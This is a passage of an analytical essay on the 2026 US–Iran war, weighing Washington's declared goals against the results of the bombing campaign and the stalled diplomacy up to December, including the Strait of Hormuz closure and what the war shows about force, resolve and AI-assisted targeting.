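Iran had no nuclear weapons in 2026, so the war there shows what superior force can achieve when nuclear retaliation is not the obstacle. Ynet's *Nearing the end?* reports that on 28 February, hours after the first strikes, President Trump promised in a video to destroy Iran's missiles and the industry that made them. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that the White House listed four goals days later: ending Iran's nuclear capabilities, "annihilating" its navy, eliminating its missiles and stopping its support for allied armed groups. Trump also signalled that he wanted regime change but did not state it as a goal. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price 2026, Associated Press) reports that he expected the war to last four to five weeks.

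The heavy bombing ended with a ceasefire on 8 April, close to that schedule. American forces used AI to find and rank targets, and struck about 13,000 of them in 38 days. The campaign's results depended on the kind of goal.

- **Navy.** The US military claimed to have sunk over 90 percent of it, according to CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?*.
- **Missiles.** CSIS also reports that Iranian missile attacks fell by 90 percent within a week. On the day of the ceasefire the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the missile programme "functionally destroyed", but Michigan Public (2026) reported that Iran's forces were degraded and still retained some capability.
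- **Nuclear programme.** Experts quoted in PolitiFact's *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's essential denuclearization* thought that American strikes in 2025 had probably set the programme back, but that the 2026 attacks had not weakened it further. The United States had not secured Iran's highly enriched uranium, the material closest to bomb fuel.
- **Regime.** The strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and dozens of other leaders on the first day. Trump later announced a "very productive Regime Change", but NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* found the same system in power in August and taking a harder line.

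Bombing achieved the most where the aim was to destroy things. Ending support for armed groups and giving up enriched uranium required decisions that the Iranian government did not make. Weisiger draws a similar lesson from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was superior in battle but did not get the political results it wanted.

### Eight months after the ceasefire

Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June to end the war. They gave themselves until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions, and missed the deadline. Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026) describes a new attempt in September, in which mediators carried messages between the two sides.

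In early December Qatar was promoting an interim deal, according to *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that draws on American media. The United States would lift its naval blockade and release some Iranian money, and Iran would let international inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, under an arrangement with Oman that Washington opposes. Talks on the nuclear programme would come only after that.

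On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said "the path of diplomacy is not closed" but Iran did not trust the United States. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that he asked Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take steps to build confidence first. A day later, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled and reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, at a lower level than in the spring.

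The strait has become one of the main issues, although it was open before the war and reopening it was not among the original goals. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) quotes an Iranian naval commander as saying that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95 percent. The commander had an interest in making Iran's control look complete, but American officials also treat the closure as a serious problem. A planner that measured progress only by the four declared goals would have missed the war's greatest harm to the United States and its allies.

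Analysts disagree about who is winning. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) described Iran as "dictating the terms of the peace", which now looks too strong because Iran has not got the blockade lifted. In CFR's *The Iran War at Six Months*, Steven Cook wrote of both a stalemate and a possible American strategic defeat, and stalemate better fits the situation in December. The campaign has also made real military gains. CSIS expects Iran to need time and money to rebuild, and thinks Israel can bomb it again because Iran has no effective air defences. If the aim had been only to weaken Iran for some years, the campaign would count as a success.

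Winter-Levy's account of bargaining between nuclear powers helps explain the result, even though only one side here had nuclear weapons. He thinks the outcome depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run greater risks. Iran's leaders were fighting for their survival, while the United States could stop at any time. Killing so many Iranian leaders may also have made a settlement harder to reach. Xinhua reports that Qatar deals with Iran's political leaders and the United Arab Emirates with the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. On 3 December US Vice President Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials, partly to make sure all the Iranians heard the same message.

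The war is strong evidence that striking targets faster does not by itself make a government yield. It is much weaker evidence about how well AI can plan strategy, because no public account shows that anyone asked an AI whether the bombing would achieve its political aims. Cook thinks Trump never expected Iran to resist as it did. Better forecasting might have corrected that mistake, but Iran had threatened for decades to close the strait, and taking that threat seriously did not require advanced AI. An AI that judged Iran's resolve correctly might have advised a smaller aim or no war at all, but the president could still have ignored it.
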